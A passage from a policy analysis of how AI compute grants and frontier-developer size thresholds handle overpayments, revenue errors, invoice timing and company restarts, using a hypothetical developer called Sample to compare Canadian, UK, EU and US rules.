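The startup then finds that its compute provider refunded $100,000 in December as a discount for heavy use. Every invoice and payment was real, so the officer who checked the quarterly claims could easily have missed the refund. At the fund's 80% rate, the startup received $80,000 too much.

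The easiest way to recover that money is to deduct it from the next claim. If there is no next claim, the funder has to ask for repayment, and a startup that has closed may have nothing left. A funder can reduce this risk by holding back the last part of the grant until it has compared the accounts with the claims.

Funding from other governments can also lead to an overpayment. Under the 2025 rules, Canadian federal, provincial and local funding together can't exceed 100% of a recipient's eligible costs, and applicants must disclose all their funding sources, including rebates and forgivable loans. If the federal fund paid $800,000 towards eligible costs of $1 million and a province added $250,000 a year after the firm applied, the total would be $50,000 over the limit, and the application form would not show it.

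Recipients submit paid bills, annual reports and financial statements, which give ISED most of what it needs for a comparison. But ISED's guide doesn't describe a final reconciliation, and it leaves repayment terms to each funding agreement. ISED also allocates money by the government's financial year, from April to March, so a startup with calendar-year accounts needs monthly records to match the two.

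The other rules differ in how much later checking they require.

| Rule or scheme | Later comparison |
|---|---|
| Canada's AI Compute Access Fund | Officials check paid bills before reimbursement, and recipients report every year |
| UK AIRR, Rapid Access | The published guidance doesn't require a later report on project costs |
| EU AI Act | Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider monitors its actual compute and notifies the Commission if the total crosses the threshold |
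| California SB 53 | The developer tests its revenue again each calendar year but doesn't have to file the result |
| US emerging growth companies | The company tests its status again every year |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer tests its status every month but doesn't have to file the figures or compare them with later accounts |

The EU's rule comes closest to checking forecast training compute against the actual figure, because a provider can't rely on its original forecast once the actual figure turns out higher. The annual test for emerging growth companies, which the SEC describes in its guidance on filing status, is also fairly reliable because listed companies publish audited accounts. A private developer in California has to decide on 1 January whether it was large in the year that ended the day before, usually long before an auditor has seen the figures.

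Correcting a legal status can have much worse consequences than correcting a payment. Suppose Sample's books showed total revenue of $49.8 million at the end of February 2030, so it believed it became large on 1 April and met all its duties on 30 June. In April 2031, its auditor finds that $400,000 of the revenue recorded in March was for services Sample had delivered in February. The correct February total was $50.2 million, so Sample became large on 1 March and met its duties a month late.

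The penalty for late registration would be about $300,000, and the maximum penalty for the late safety framework would be about $30 million. The bill doesn't specify what a developer should do when it discovers such an error. Since Sample never had to report its revenue, it has no earlier filing to correct. An honest firm would probably tell the government anyway, but a rule that waived penalties for prompt corrections would give less honest firms a reason to do the same.

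### Why firms get easier rules

The main argument for easier rules is that audits and compliance work cost a small firm proportionally more. Holdings quotes $22,000 for an audit of a small nonprofit, and an audit at that price would take more than 2% of a startup's $1 million budget. If several funders and regulators each required separate checks, the startup could spend a good part of its money on them. Established companies can spread these costs over more business, so strict rules can protect them from new competitors.

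This argument is much weaker for a firm like Sample, which spends $600 million a year. Sample has a better case for extra time, because an auditor can't examine a year that hasn't ended. A sensible rule might let such a firm report its own estimate at first, but require monthly bank and compute records, and an audited figure once one exists.

Easier rules may also make the figures less accurate. HMRC found a higher error rate among smaller companies, which is a reason to keep some checks on them. This doesn't show that lighter rules caused the errors, since those companies also have fewer accountants.

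### Staying small or starting again

Easier rules give a firm a reason to stay just below the threshold, but that reason is weaker when the firm has to give up more to stay there. Suppose the large-tier duties would cost Sample $250,000 a month, and a new contract would bring in $1 million a month in profit before those duties. Delaying the contract to avoid the duties would leave Sample $750,000 a month worse off, so it should sign.

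Moving an invoice is much cheaper. If Sample could push $400,000 of revenue from the last week of February into March, it would put off the duties for a month at almost no cost. A checker should look closely at sales around the end of a month and compare the date on each invoice with the date when the customer could first use the service. This ordinary accounting check requires no knowledge of AI.

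A laboratory whose revenue never exceeds $1.38 million a month earns less than $50 million over 36 months, so it can spend any amount on training without becoming a large developer. The AI thresholds are too new for anyone to know whether firms are keeping their revenue low on purpose.

A firm's owners can also try to keep the easier rules by closing it and starting a new company. The FRONTIER Act adds up the spending and revenue of affiliates, so this shouldn't work while the same people control both companies, apart from the possible gap for direct ownership. But if the old company no longer exists, or has new owners, the size test doesn't clearly count its past spending. Elsewhere, the bill requires a privately held developer to disclose who owned large stakes in its predecessor when it registers, and it makes an emergency order binding on a developer's successors. The size definition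 would be harder to avoid if it also included predecessors.

A large laboratory would find it difficult to start again as a new company. Its compute providers, investors and employees would have to agree to new contracts, and moving its models and chips could lead to a large tax bill. A small grant applicant faces fewer obstacles. Canada's 2025 call allowed one application per business number and capped each project at $5 million of eligible costs, so a founder with two companies could in principle have applied for two projects. Officials could catch this by comparing the directors and project descriptions, since applicants have to submit both.

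A law could reduce the incentive to time sales by changing a firm's status only after two consecutive years above the threshold. One well-timed invoice would then matter less, and a firm with a single unusually good year would avoid the heavier duties. But Sample, which first meets both tests in 2030, would not become a large developer until January 2032, after it had spent $2.4 billion. For AI developers that grow this fast, a monthly test with a simple way to correct mistakes seems better, even though it has to start from unaudited figures.
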